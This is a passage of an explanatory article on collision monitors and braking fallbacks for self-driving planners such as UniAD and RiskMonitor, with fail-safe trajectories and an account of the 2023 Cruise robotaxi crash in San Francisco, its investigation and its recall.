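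Ljungbergh and colleagues found that UniAD's original plan led to a collision in 88% of the runs with a stationary vehicle, although the network usually located that vehicle correctly. A simple program that used UniAD's detections and braked for anything less than 2 seconds ahead collided in only 9.6% of these runs. This is good evidence for separating the monitor from the planner, because a simple rule made better use of the detections than the planner did.

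For the monitor test, Xiong and colleagues used a version of UniAD with a final step that moves the planned path away from other road users. After the first alarm, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² and kept its brakes on until the end of the run. The figures are the share of runs with a collision.

| Other vehicle | UniAD alone | With the rule | With RiskMonitor-T | With RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
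| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Approaching head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Crossing from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

Braking nearly eliminated collisions with stationary vehicles, but 55.6% of the head-on runs using RiskMonitor-G still ended in a collision. Late or missing alarms explain part of this. All three monitors triggered the same braking, yet their head-on collision rates ranged from 43.6% with RiskMonitor-T to 81.6%. RiskMonitor-G's alarms therefore account for at least 12 percentage points of its collision rate, though this estimate is rough because the head-on runs come from only five recorded scenes.

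Braking is also a poor response to an oncoming car. Ljungbergh and colleagues designed the head-on runs so that braking could reduce the force of the impact but only steering could prevent it. Suppose the alarm comes when the cars are 80 m apart and each is travelling at 10 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes immediately, it stops after about 10 m. If the oncoming car stays in the lane, it covers the remaining 70 m and hits the ego vehicle 7 seconds after the alarm. If the alarm came one second later, the ego vehicle would still stop before the impact, and the oncoming car would hit it at the same speed. Moving 2 m sideways at 4 m/s² takes one second and would avoid the collision if there is free space beside the car.

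Many head-on runs still ended without a collision after braking. The other vehicle probably follows a path timed to meet a moving ego vehicle, so it may cross the lane and miss one that has stopped early enough. In those runs, an earlier alarm would help even without steering. Xiong and colleagues do not report when the alarms sounded, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 43.6% is due to late alarms and how much to the choice of braking. Braking from the start of every run would separate the two causes by removing any alarm delay.

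Braking can also reduce the speed of an impact, which the collision rate doesn't measure. Ljungbergh and colleagues gave partial credit for slower impacts, and their simple braking program scored 1.80 out of 5 in the head-on runs although it collided every time. By their formula, it reduced the impact speed by about 45% on average. UniAD's original plan scored 0.10. Xiong and colleagues measured only whether a collision happened.

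A fallback that steers can turn the car into the other vehicle, which a fixed rule to brake cannot do. The final step in UniAD sometimes moved points on the planned path to the wrong side of the other vehicle, so the car steered into it and accelerated just before impact.

### The cost of needless stops

Every run in this simulator contains a danger, so a device that braked at the start of every run would score well without detecting anything. Xiong and colleagues did not include such a device in their comparison. The fall from 63.9% to 23.7% therefore shows that braking helps in these scenes, but not how much of the benefit comes from the monitor distinguishing dangerous plans from safe ones.

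Their method of setting the threshold does not account for the harm from stopping either. They chose the threshold that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, whereas the threshold rule for warnings and braking compares the harm from a collision with the harm from an intervention. On the data used to set the thresholds, RiskMonitor-G flagged 6 to 20% of the harmless plans. If it flagged 6% in ordinary traffic at two plans a second, it would raise an alarm about every 8 seconds, and a single alarm stops the car. The rate in ordinary traffic should be lower, because the harmless plans in the simulator come from dangerous scenes.

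Needless braking is a known problem in robotaxis. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, recalled 1,194 automated driving systems in August 2024. According to the recall notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), the cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. Braking at that moment is especially dangerous because the road user behind has little room to stop.

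### Fail-safe trajectories

A fallback can be a planned path instead of a fixed command to brake. Xiong and colleagues describe a method that Pek and colleagues published in 2020. It checks each intended trajectory against the predicted movements of other road users while the car is driving. If the trajectory is unsafe, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory that ends at a standstill.

Before the car carries out the next part of its plan, it needs to verify that it will still be able to stop afterwards. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s², and is 30 m from a stationary obstacle. It needs 25 m to stop. If the next part of the plan keeps the same speed for 0.2 seconds, the car will be 26 m from the obstacle and can still stop, so the check accepts it. Another 0.2 seconds at that speed would leave only 22 m, so the check rejects it and the car starts to brake. RiskMonitor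 does not make this check, because it looks only 3 seconds ahead.

A fail-safe trajectory may also include steering. In the head-on example, the car could steer into a free space at the side of the road and stop there. It would have to find this space and confirm that it is free, which requires information that the risk score does not contain.

Xiong and colleagues object that such checks rely on accurate predictions of other road users, which the planners they tested do not guarantee. A check can allow for a range of possible movements instead of a single prediction, but it then rejects more plans, and it still gives no protection against objects that the sensors miss. RiskMonitor can learn from the planner's past errors, so the two methods could be combined, with the vehicle switching from its plan to a verified trajectory when RiskMonitor raises an alarm.

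Another proposal is a smoother controller, with gentler braking when the predicted risk is lower. This would be more comfortable, but braking in proportion to the risk score can be too weak.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She had been crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

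Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their reports into one timeline.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the Cruise car's lane while the car accelerates |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
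| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.41 | The software predicts an imminent collision |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The software did not consider collisions between two other road users, so it did not treat the situation as dangerous before the Nissan hit her. According to Exponent's analysis, the automated car would have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. Given its speed at that moment, it would have needed to decelerate at about 5.2 m/s², ignoring any brake delay. That is well within what a car can do on a dry road.

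The more unusual failure came after the impact, when the Cruise robotaxi pulled over. Cruise explained in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, that a Collision Detection Subsystem both detected collisions and chose the response. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay there. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car pulled over because the software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact.

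The subsystem correctly detected a collision, but the right response depended on where the woman was. Cruise's car increased the danger by trying to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is itself a hazard. Engineers call the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition, though Koopman points out that it does not have to carry the lowest possible risk.

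Axios reports Exponent's finding that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, but Koopman cites details from the same investigation that make this sound too favourable. The software lost track of the pedestrian 2 seconds before the impact and recognised her only intermittently afterwards. At impact, the car's body largely hid her from its lidar. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, but after the collision the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

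A much simpler check finally stopped the car. About 2 seconds after the car began to pull over, a front wheel spun because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. The software detected the wheel slip, switched to a degraded mode and slowed the car to a stop. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 m. Like the monitors that Koopman and Wagner proposed, the check only had to detect that the car was not moving as it should, without recognising a pedestrian.

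Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from remote staff, because the software had recent evidence that someone had probably been hit. Staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. If it had stayed still until they connected, they could have seen from the video that it must not move.

On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise later acknowledged that the state's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. On 7 November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 driving systems. According to Cruise's description of the defect, which NHTSA quotes, the car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise updated the software in its supervised test cars, and NHTSA recorded that driverless cars would get the repair before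 returning to service.

A car that stays stopped after more collisions is less dangerous to anyone under it, but it blocks the road more often. Before the crash, Cruise's cars had already caused conflict with the city by obstructing traffic and emergency crews.
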